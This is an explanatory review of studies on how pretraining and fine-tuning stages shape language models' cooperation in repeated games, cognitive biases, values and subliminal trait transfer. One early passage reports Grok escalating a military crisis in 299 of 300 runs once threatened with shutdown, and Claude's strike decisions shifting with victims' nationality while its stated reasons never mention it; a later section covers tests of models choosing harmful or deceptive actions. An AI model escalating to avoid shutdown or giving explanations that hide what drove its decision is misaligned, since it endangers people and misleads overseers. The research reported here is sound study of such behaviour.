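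Some newer studies change one feature at a time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same crisis and varies only the language of the prompt. Some recommend a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark repeats its runs and shuffles the order of the answers. It also cites earlier work in which rerunning the same crisis changed a model's decisions.

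### Two exploratory tests of newer models

Two small tests from November 2026 cover newer models. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) asked models from several families about AI strategy and the long-term future, including how to run a leading AI company and how to distribute charitable funds. The models agreed on many questions but differed more about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. Gundlach calls the work exploratory. It took about two weeks and was designed so that each run cost less than $20. The models also answered without facing an opponent, and Abels and colleagues found that preferences measured this way can differ from those a model shows in a game.

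*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a similarly informal test, put versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi in charge of countries in a crisis. In one scenario, a small version of the crossed experiment, an AI had to respond to a minor naval incident, and all five models de-escalated every time. Fitoussi then added a sentence saying the AI would be shut down if it de-escalated again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the others continued to de-escalate, except for Kimi in two of 120 runs. The result depended on the combination of model and prompt, since the added sentence had no effect on most models and Grok was no more aggressive than the others without it.

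In another scenario, a country could save 1,000 of its civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5's decision depended heavily on who they were:

| Civilians on the other side | Strikes in 32 runs |
|---|---|
| American | 0 |
| Israeli | 3 |
| French | 13 |
| From a fictional country | 21 |
| Russian | 26 |
| Chinese | 27 |
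| Iranian | 27 |

When Claude played the United States against China, it struck in 10 of 12 runs and argued that the strike was proportionate. When it played China against the United States in an otherwise identical scenario, it never struck and argued that killing civilians would be wrong. Claude never mentioned nationality in its explanations. The reasons models write in wargames may therefore leave out what changed the decision, which is also a problem for Payne's analysis because much of it relies on such reasons.

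Fitoussi found a weaker form of the pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5 and none in Claude Opus 5.5. All three models are from Anthropic and the same generation, so neither the developer nor the family name is enough to predict the behaviour. The cause would have to be something that differs between them, such as their size or part of their training.

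## Seven model lineages compared before and after each training stage

In the older wargame experiment, the one base model chose nuclear attacks far more often than the tuned models, but it often didn't seem to be playing the game. Testing a base model and its own later versions in the same games is a better way to find out what training changes. In *CoopShift*, Liu and colleagues did this with 21 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from seven open lineages.

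Showing models a longer record of past rounds lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 points after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 points after preference or reward training. The researchers conclude that post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, amplifies the decline. The pattern holds in six of the seven lineages. Average cooperation also fell after post-training, but much of that fall comes from three base models that cooperated almost every time and may just have been picking the first option.

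### The memory curse

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same team, had described the decline a few months earlier. In its experiments, copies of seven tuned open models played each other in four games for up to 500 rounds. Each model saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds.

Cooperation declined as models saw more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, even though players who remember more can reward and punish each other more accurately. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 per cent or more. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6 per cent when it saw 80. The researchers call this decline the *memory curse*, and it depends on the game as well as the model. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see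 any past rounds, but its cooperation rate in the trust game fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent.

A likely mechanism is that a defection stays in a two-round record for two rounds but in an 80-round record for 80. With the longer record, one lapse can prompt retaliation for many more rounds, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record.

To check that prompt length was not causing the low cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then cooperated 97.4 per cent of the time instead of 6.9 per cent, while GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rose only from 3.4 to 36.3 per cent. For Llama 3.3 70B, inventing the older rounds raised cooperation more than removing them did, since it had cooperated only 50.8 per cent of the time when it saw only two real rounds.

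In a small fine-tuning experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 written rationales from the public goods game, chosen because they discussed future consequences. The training changed the model's play in several games. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in the public goods game and from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which was not in the training data. The researchers did not select rationales by the move that followed, but 98 per cent of those that discussed future consequences ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught Mistral to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

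All seven models had already been through post-training, so the experiment could not show at which stage the curse appeared.

### Seven lineages and seven games

*CoopShift* tests each lineage's base model, the checkpoint after SFT, and a checkpoint after preference or reward training. The seven lineages are the five already described (OLMo 3, SmolLM2, Tülu 3, Zephyr and Nemotron-Cascade), InternLM2, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and DeepSeekMath, a DeepSeek model for mathematics. The last stage is DPO in four lineages, RLHF in InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, and GRPO in DeepSeekMath.

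| Game | What counts as cooperating | Payoff settings |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Paying into the shared pool | 8 |
| Commons dilemma | Taking less from a shared resource | 16 |
| Donation game | Paying a cost to benefit each of two other players | 12 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Paying for a benefit that everyone gets if anyone pays | 12 |
| Assurance game | Joining a project that succeeds only if enough players join | 8 |
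| Trust game | Investing, or returning money to the investor | 12 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Claiming a high amount when the lower claimant gets a bonus | 16 |

The main results average over the first six games, which offer two actions each. The traveler's dilemma has up to 64 possible claims, so Liu and colleagues report it separately, measuring where the claim falls between the lowest and highest allowed.

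Copies of the same checkpoint played each other in 200-round matches, with a record of either the last two rounds or the last 40. They were told that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and that they should aim for the highest long-run payoff. Before each move, the model wrote a short rationale. Each combination of checkpoint, payoff setting and record length was run five times, for a total of 17,640 matches. The checkpoints also made one-shot decisions, with no past rounds and no mention of future ones.

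### Where the extra decline appears

The analysis uses a *difference in differences*. For each checkpoint, one first subtracts the cooperation rate with two visible rounds from the rate with 40. One then compares these changes between stages:

extra change at SFT = [SFT(40) − SFT(2)] − [base(40) − base(2)]

On average, this is −8.1 − (−1.2), or −6.9 percentage points. Preference or reward training adds another −10.9 − (−8.1), or −2.8 points. About 70 per cent of the total extra decline of nearly 10 points is therefore already present after SFT. Subtracting twice removes a model's general level of cooperation, so a checkpoint that cooperates uniformly less does not count as more cursed.

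| Lineage | Base | After SFT | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Average** | **−1.2** | **−8.1** | **−10.9** |

Every post-trained checkpoint cooperated less when the record was longer. Post-training amplified this decline in every lineage except InternLM2. Its base model had the largest decline of the seven, and SFT made it smaller.

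With only seven lineages, the averages are imprecise. The extra 6.9 points at SFT have a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 13.7 points, which barely excludes zero. Leaving out SmolLM2, by far the smallest model, lowers the estimate to 5.4 points and widens the interval to include zero. The interval for the further 2.8 points runs from a decline of 6.9 to a rise of 1.2, so the data do not show that the last stage adds anything.

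### When the partners change too

In self-play, a model's partners are copies of itself, so replacing a base model with its SFT version also replaces its partners. The figures therefore describe how a group of identical models behaves, and a small change in one model's responses can greatly change the group's behavior.

Suppose two copies of a model each cooperate with probability a after the other cooperated and with probability b after it defected. In a long match, their cooperation rate settles at

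p = b / (1 − a + b).

If a is 0.98 and b is 0.10, the pair cooperates 83 per cent of the time. Lowering a, which is how often the model returns cooperation, to 0.95 reduces that rate to 67 per cent. An eight-point decline in self-play cooperation could therefore result from SFT changing the model's responses by much less than eight points.

Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by giving different checkpoints the same saved records from public goods games. When the prompt mentioned a likely next round, showing the record rather than hiding it lowered contributions by 16.3 points in SFT models and 22.0 points in the later checkpoints. When the prompt described the round as the last, the reduction was larger in SFT models, at 15.7 points compared with 12.0, but the interval for this reversal includes zero.

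This test left out the base models, so it doesn't cover the step from base to SFT, where most of the extra decline appears. It also compared a visible record with no record, rather than 40 rounds with two. A test could isolate the effect of SFT by giving a base model and its SFT version identical records of both lengths, or by having both play against the same fixed strategies.

### Are the base models playing the game?

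On average, post-training seems to make models much less cooperative. With 40 rounds visible, cooperation in the public goods game falls from 58 per cent in base models to 38 per cent after SFT and 37 per cent after the last stage. In the donation game, it falls from 54 per cent to 14 per cent and then to 10 per cent.

But the base models' average rate stayed between 53 and 54 per cent as the researchers varied the total benefit of a donation from 1.1 to 2.4 times its cost. Choosing at random would give a similar average, but the individual lineages show that the models aren't doing that. The next table gives each checkpoint's rate, averaged over all the payoffs.

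| Lineage (base model) | Public goods: base | SFT | Last stage | Donation: base | SFT | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 (Llama 3.1) | 98% | 38% | 30% | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Zephyr (Mistral) | 48% | 54% | 89% | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| Nemotron-Cascade (Qwen3) | 16% | 53% | 41% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
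| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

In the donation game, only the Mistral and InternLM2 base models donate anywhere near 50 per cent of the time. Three others nearly always donate and two almost never do, and these extremes happen to average out to about half.

In the public goods game, the average fall in cooperation after SFT came entirely from the three lineages with highly cooperative base models. In the other four, average cooperation rose from 28 per cent to 38 per cent after SFT and to 47 per cent after the last stage. In the donation game, average cooperation in those four still fell, but from 23 to 16 per cent, a drop of 7 points instead of 40.

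A base model that cooperates 99 per cent of the time may favor cooperation, or it may choose the same label in every game. The traveler's dilemma helps distinguish these explanations. In the memory curse experiments, the first option, A0, was the cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods game and trust game, but the lowest and least cooperative claim in the traveler's dilemma. If *CoopShift* used the same order, a model that always picked the first option would look perfectly cooperative in the other six games and very uncooperative in the traveler's dilemma.

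SmolLM2's base model fits this description. It cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in the first five games in the list above, but its average claim in the traveler's dilemma was only 4 per cent of the way up the range. After SFT, its average claim rose to 62 per cent of the way up, while its cooperation in the other games fell. The DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 base models show a weaker form of the pattern, with average claims around 30 per cent of the way up, compared with 50 per cent for random choice.

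A preference for the first option would also explain why post-trained models were more cooperative than base models on average only in the traveler's dilemma. Liu and colleagues do not mention changing the order or the labels, whereas Affonso changed both. Rerunning the base models with the two options swapped would be an easy way to test this explanation.

Action labels can still affect a model's choices after post-training. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the three tuned models that always cooperated stopped doing so when the researchers replaced the words Cooperate and Defect with neutral labels.

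Two of the base models, OLMo 3's and Qwen3's, do seem to respond to the game. OLMo 3's base model donated 2 per cent of the time but joined the assurance project 96 per cent of the time, where joining gives a better payoff if the others join. In the volunteer's dilemma, its cooperation fell from 83 to 30 per cent as the cost of volunteering rose, a larger response than any post-trained checkpoint showed. Qwen3's base model also distinguished sharply between games. InternLM2's base model is harder to classify. It cooperated 35 to 46 per cent of the time in five very different games, which looks close to random, but it also reacted to the longer record more than any other base model.

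Other evidence shows that base models can use a game's history. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their tuned versions predicted about 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model's predictions were better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Tuned models did better in one-shot games and in the first round of repeated ones, before there was any history.

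However, these results do not validate the base models' rates in *CoopShift*. Shapira and colleagues read the probability a model gave to each possible answer, and excluded pairs in which either model gave less than 80 per cent in total to valid answers. *CoopShift* requires a base model to write a rationale and then choose, which is harder for a model without instruction training. Predicting what people do is also a different task from playing for points.

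Post-training made the models more responsive to payoffs. As the return on each contributed unit in the public goods game fell from 0.8 to 0.4, average contributions dropped by 3 points in base models, 10 after SFT and 11 after the last stage. Some of the fall in cooperation across training may therefore reflect models starting to take the game's rules into account rather than becoming more selfish.

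Less cooperation can leave a group better off. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough. When volunteering costs 87.5 per cent of the benefit B, a group of three averages B − 0.875B/3, or 0.71B per player, if exactly one player volunteers, but only 0.125B if all three do. SmolLM2's base model volunteered 99.5 per cent of the time at that cost, so its groups wasted most of the benefit. In the public goods and donation games, however, every contribution raises the group's total, and the post-trained models earned less on average than the base models.

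### One-shot decisions and repeated play

Evaluations often ask a model for a single decision. In that setting, preference or reward training appeared to increase cooperation in four of the five games below. In repeated play with 40 visible rounds, most of those gains disappeared or became losses.

| Game | One-shot: change from SFT to last stage | Repeated play: change from SFT to last stage |
|---|---|---|
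| Public goods | +8.6 points | −0.8 |
| Commons dilemma | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Donation game | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance game | +1.9 | +1.6 |

The volunteer's dilemma provides the best evidence, because all seven lineages moved in the same direction between the two settings. In the public goods and commons games, five of seven did, and the lineages vary too much for the averages to be reliable. The trust game showed the opposite pattern, with the last stage lowering one-shot cooperation by 3.9 points and leaving cooperation in repeated play almost unchanged.

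Repeated play adds both a past and a future to a one-shot game. To isolate the effect of the future, Liu and colleagues gave all the checkpoints the same scripted records and told them either that the round was the last or that another would follow with 99 per cent probability. Mentioning a future raised restraint in the commons dilemma by 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 after the last stage. In the public goods game it made almost no difference on average. The checkpoints contributed 74 per cent of the time even when told that the round was the last, although contributing then always lowers the player's payoff.

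An evaluator who tests only single decisions could therefore misjudge how a training stage affects agents that interact repeatedly.

### Seven stages of Nemotron-Cascade

Most lineages in the study have only one checkpoint after SFT. For Nemotron-Cascade, the researchers tested six checkpoints after the base model. They used 82 payoff settings, slightly different from those in the main comparison. The table averages the six two-action games.

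| Checkpoint | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible | Change with longer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% | −6.4 |
| SFT | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| RLHF | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| Instruction-following training | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| Mathematics training | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| Coding training | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
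| Software-engineering training | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% | −10.4 |

The last five rows show successive rounds of reinforcement learning. RLHF raised one-shot cooperation by 12 points and lowered cooperation with the long record visible by 7. The next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, raised cooperation with the long record visible by 17 points, although neither its stated purpose nor its reward involved cooperation. With 40 rounds visible, the final model cooperated as often as the base model, but its cooperation had fallen more from its level with the shorter record.

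This path affects the main result because *CoopShift* uses the RLHF checkpoint to represent Nemotron-Cascade after preference or reward training, and that checkpoint has the steepest decline of the seven. Using Nvidia's final model instead would reduce the average decline at the last stage from 10.9 points to about 9.6, and the further decline after SFT from 2.8 points to about 1.5.

Each row also reports results for a single trained checkpoint. The repeated games measure how much that checkpoint's play varies, but not how much the checkpoint itself would differ if Nvidia repeated the same training.

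### Base model or training stage

The next table compares the effects of lineage and training stage, using the published cooperation rates for 40 visible rounds. It shows the spread between lineages at a given stage and the average change from one stage to the next. Spread is the standard deviation of the seven lineages' cooperation rates, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Game | Spread: base | Spread: SFT | Spread: last stage | Average change, base to SFT | Average change, SFT to last stage |
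|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 16 | 28 | −20 | −1 |
| Commons dilemma | 27 | 16 | 11 | −34 | −7 |
| Donation game | 42 | 11 | 12 | −40 | −4 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 27 | 14 | 15 | −29 | −7 |
| Assurance game | 22 | 11 | 10 | −10 | +2 |

In four of the five games, the differences between base models are about as large as the average effect of SFT, or larger. SFT then brings the lineages much closer together. In the donation game, part of this convergence is a floor effect, because rates close to zero leave little room for differences.

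A base model's play only weakly predicts how its SFT version plays. Across the seven lineages, the correlation between base and SFT rates ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the game. The correlation between SFT and final-stage rates ranges from 0.4 to 0.9. Seven lineages are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference suggests that a lineage's position relative to the others is mostly set by the end of SFT.

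Preference and reward training after SFT produced small average changes, but some models changed substantially in opposite directions. In the public goods game, GRPO lowered DeepSeekMath's cooperation from 36 to 4 per cent, while DPO raised Zephyr's from 54 to 89 per cent. Average cooperation across all seven lineages fell by less than one percentage point.

The effect of SFT also varies widely. Liu and colleagues split the variation in the change from base to SFT into differences between lineages and differences between payoff settings. Lineage accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in the public goods game and 90 per cent in the commons dilemma, so the effect depends far more on which model received SFT, and on which data, than on the game's payoffs.

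This doesn't rule out that pretraining influences the models' choices. If the base models chose by label rather than payoff, their cooperation rates are a poor measure of any tendency they learned from text, and such a tendency might appear only once the model can follow the rules. Each lineage also has its own example answers, so both the base model and the data still differ between lineages.

The organisation that did the later training doesn't explain the results well either. The Allen Institute for AI trained both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, but after SFT, OLMo 3 contributed 7 per cent of the time in the public goods game and Tülu 3 contributed 38 per cent. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 and Zephyr differed by 16 points after SFT and by 53 after DPO, although Zephyr is also about four times as large.

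Researchers can control the data much more closely when they train the checkpoints themselves. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) studied political preferences this way, using 297 checkpoints trained from one base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers varied the order of SFT, DPO and GRPO and the mix of Republican and Democratic material at each stage. After a first round of SFT with mixes of 0, 50 and 100 per cent, the models' agreement scores were 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98, so their preferences closely followed the data. A similar experiment with cooperative and competitive examples would show how far SFT data determine play in games.

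All 21 checkpoints in *CoopShift* have about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The memory curse also appears in some tuned models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the curse also grows during SFT in models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, since their earlier checkpoints are private.

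## Swapping training data between models to find the source

Each of the seven lineages that Liu and colleagues tested had its own base model and its own example answers, so a difference between two lineages after SFT could come from either. *Cross-tuning* separates the two by fine-tuning each of two base models separately on each set of answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky introduced the method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) to study cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). Models with the same base had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same answers, and the researchers concluded that pretraining shapes biases most. However, chance differences between training runs were larger than either effect, and the tests included no games.

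### What a swap can reveal

Suppose base model A normally gets dataset 1 and base model B normally gets dataset 2. The next table gives invented cooperation rates for all four combinations of model and dataset under three explanations.

| Explanation | A with data 1 | A with data 2 | B with data 1 | B with data 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base matters | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Only the data matter | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
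| Only the combination matters | 60% | 30% | 30% | 60% |

Without a swap, researchers see only the first and last columns of results. The first two explanations both predict 60 per cent against 30 in those columns, so these results can't distinguish them. The third predicts no difference between the columns, even though changing only the base or only the data would change the result. Researchers can tell the explanations apart using the two swapped models in the middle columns.

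Writing A1 for the rate of base A with dataset 1, and so on, the three effects are:

base effect = ½ × [(A1 + A2) − (B1 + B2)]

data effect = ½ × [(A1 + B1) − (A2 + B2)]

interaction = ½ × [(A1 − A2) − (B1 − B2)]

In each row of the table, one effect is 30 points and the other two are zero. Real results are usually a mixture.

### Two models, two datasets and 32 biases

Itzhak and colleagues used OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. Both have public training data, and their usual fine-tuned versions lean in opposite directions on some biases. OLMo is usually instruction-tuned on Tulu 2, a curated set of dialogues, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

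The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the newly added weights, so any differences among the three models for a given combination are due to chance.

Each bias test compares answers to two versions of a question. In the anchoring test, a manager has to decide how much testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. One version begins with the question of whether the share should be more than 74 per cent, which might pull the answer upwards. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the model's answers shifted in the direction that people's answers typically do, and 0 means no systematic shift.

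Three of the biases came close to the three invented patterns. The figures are averages over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect (the wording of equivalent options changes the choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion (losses count for more than equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias (seeking information that can't affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

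The framing effect depended on the base model, with all six OLMo models scoring higher than all six T5 models. Loss aversion depended on the fine-tuning data, and all six models trained on Tulu scored higher than all six trained on Flan. Information bias was high on average only in the T5 models trained on Flan.

To see which pattern was most common, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured how well the points grouped by base model and by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for clearly separate groups and about 0 for no grouping. They calculated it once with a single score per bias and once with 6,000 scores from individual scenarios. The last column shows a check on six models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

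| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base scored better every time than grouping them by training data, but all the scores are close to zero, so the groups overlap a lot. An algorithm that sorted the OLMo and T5 models into two groups without knowing their origin also reproduced the split by base, with two exceptions. On the 32 bias scores, models with the same base were 11 per cent closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same data were 4 per cent closer than models with different data.

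The Llama 2 and Mistral check is weaker than it looks. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split by base model would happen by chance one time in ten. One group of developers also fine-tuned all three Mistral models, while others fine-tuned the three Llama 2 models, so a difference between the groups could come from either the base model or the later training. Cross-tuning is meant to remove this confounding.

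### How much depends on the random seed

Three training runs of OLMo on Tulu produced models that scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher who had trained only the third model would have reported the opposite bias from the first two. The three models were about equally capable, with 45 or 46 per cent correct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

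The chance variation between seeds, which Itzhak and colleagues call moderate, was about as large as the biases being measured. The standard deviation across seeds was typically about 0.1, and so was the average score's distance from zero.

The published scores make it possible to split the variance between the 12 models, pooled over all 32 biases:

| Source | Share of variance | After removing the amount expected by chance |
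|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 13% |
| Instruction data | 13% | 6% |
| Combination of base and data | 11% | 4% |
| Random seed | 56% | 76% |

With only three seeds per combination, chance alone would produce about 7 per cent in each of the first three rows. Allowing for that, the base mattered about twice as much as the instruction data, which supports the paper's ranking of the two. But changing only the seed changed the scores more than changing either the base or the data.

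This is a reason for caution in studies of games, which usually test only one trained copy of each model. Scores averaged over seeds are more reliable. They correlated with the scores of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

### What the swap left mixed together

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text. T5 is larger and has separate components for reading the input and writing the answer, while OLMo uses one component for both. A pattern that stays with the base model after the swap could come from any of these differences.

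The fine-tuning may also have understated the effect of the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues used *LoRA*, which needs less compute than full training because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting T5 models did not reproduce some of the strongest biases of Google's fully trained version. Status quo bias was 0.86 in the original and averaged 0.19 in the new models, while in-group bias fell from 0.90 to 0.19. If full training on all of Flan produced those biases, the data can affect a model's biases much more than the swap showed.

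The experiment also included no preference or reward training, and all the models are now old. Some of the tests, such as the one for in-group bias, involve other people, but those people can't respond to what the model does. The results are therefore a reason to investigate whether pretraining influences strategic play, but they don't measure that influence.

### Later swaps with values and politeness

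Fine-tuning data had a much clearer effect in a study of political and social values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3 on two instruction datasets, this time updating all the weights. The datasets were WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. The researchers then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

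The models moved towards the stances in their training data. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

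Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training rarely changes these values. That is a little too strong, since one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points. They also found that the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually express similar values, which provides little signal for changing a model's values. When they built pairs whose answers expressed clearly different values, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way.

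Another experiment swapped the feedback instead of the example answers. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained one Qwen and one Llama model, each on two feedback datasets with two methods. They then asked the models what a speaker would say about a friend's cake that deserved, for instance, one star out of five. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to making the friend feel good.

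Both the starting model and the feedback affected how informative the trained model was. Models trained on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, were more informative than those trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness. But Qwen remained more informative than Llama whichever dataset it was trained on. Both starting models had already been through their developers' instruction training, so this difference may not come from pretraining.

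A starting model can also influence the *reward model* built from it, which scores answers during RLHF. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The same contrast appeared in the original pretrained models.

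Training on 77,000 human preferences narrowed this gap but did not close it. About 100,000 substantially reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between Qwen and either of them. A company that builds both its assistant and its reward model from the same base model could therefore pass on the base model's leanings twice, once directly and once through the reward model.

### Changing only the pretraining text

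The most direct way to avoid differences in architecture is to pretrain several copies of the same design. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI systems and then giving all the models identical SFT and DPO. Each test described a dilemma and offered two actions, one of which was harmful or deceptive but useful to the AI.

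The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. For the last column, the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Before later training | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% |

The added stories made up only about 1 per cent of the text, and they also reduced bad choices on questions for which the researchers had written no stories. The models had the same architecture and later training, so the pretraining text must have caused the difference, unless it arose by chance in the training run. The error bars include variation between prompts but not between repeated pretraining runs, which would have taken about 20,000 hours on high-end chips per model.

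The effect sometimes reversed after later training. Stories about badly behaved AI initially raised the share of bad choices from 45 to 51 per cent, but after later training, the model trained on those stories made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a related interaction, in which the last stretch of pretraining affected how much the same DPO or reinforcement learning weakened a model's tendency to refuse requests.

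A team at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of safety and cheating, these models behaved much like the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. This suggests that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety behaviour. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two, and the team warns against assuming that the result applies to other model families.

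### Levels and patterns

Bhatia and colleagues measured the level of each stance and found that models took on the stances in their fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured which models resembled each other and found that biases followed the base model. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose model A cooperates 90 per cent of the time in the public goods game and 70 per cent in the trust game, while model B does the reverse. SFT then lowers every rate by 40 percentage points, so A cooperates 50 and 30 per cent of the time, and B 30 and 50 per cent. Fine-tuning has greatly reduced cooperation, but A is still more cooperative than B in the public goods game and less cooperative in the trust game.

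Itzhak and colleagues compared fine-tuned models only with each other when grouping them, so their method would miss a change that both datasets made to both base models. The fall in average cooperation after SFT in *CoopShift* is therefore compatible with the base model having a lasting influence.

A result can be compatible with an origin in the base model without being evidence for it. In *CoopShift*, a base model's cooperation rate only weakly predicted its rate after supervised fine-tuning. The base could still matter if, as Itzhak and colleagues suggest, pretraining leaves a *latent bias* that may become visible only after the model learns to answer instructions. To detect it, researchers would have to fine-tune the same base on two different datasets and check whether the two resulting models behave similarly.

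### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The content of a dataset doesn't fully determine what a model learns from it. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, after which the student also preferred owls. This worked mainly when teacher and student came from the same starting model.

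In Blank and colleagues' explanation, the instruction has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed set of values, called a *steering vector*, to the teacher's internal activity. This makes the teacher favour owls and also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also makes it favour owls. A different model doesn't have this link between owls and those numbers.

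Their tests support this account. Undoing the student's change along the learned vector removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. Vectors from OLMo also did not help predict the numbers Qwen wrote.

In the swap table, subliminal learning is an interaction between base model and data, because training on the same numbers changes one base but not another. This also complicates cross-tuning. If a relative of base A wrote the answers in a dataset, training on them might pass a trait to A but not to B, and what looks like an effect of the base would come partly from the data.

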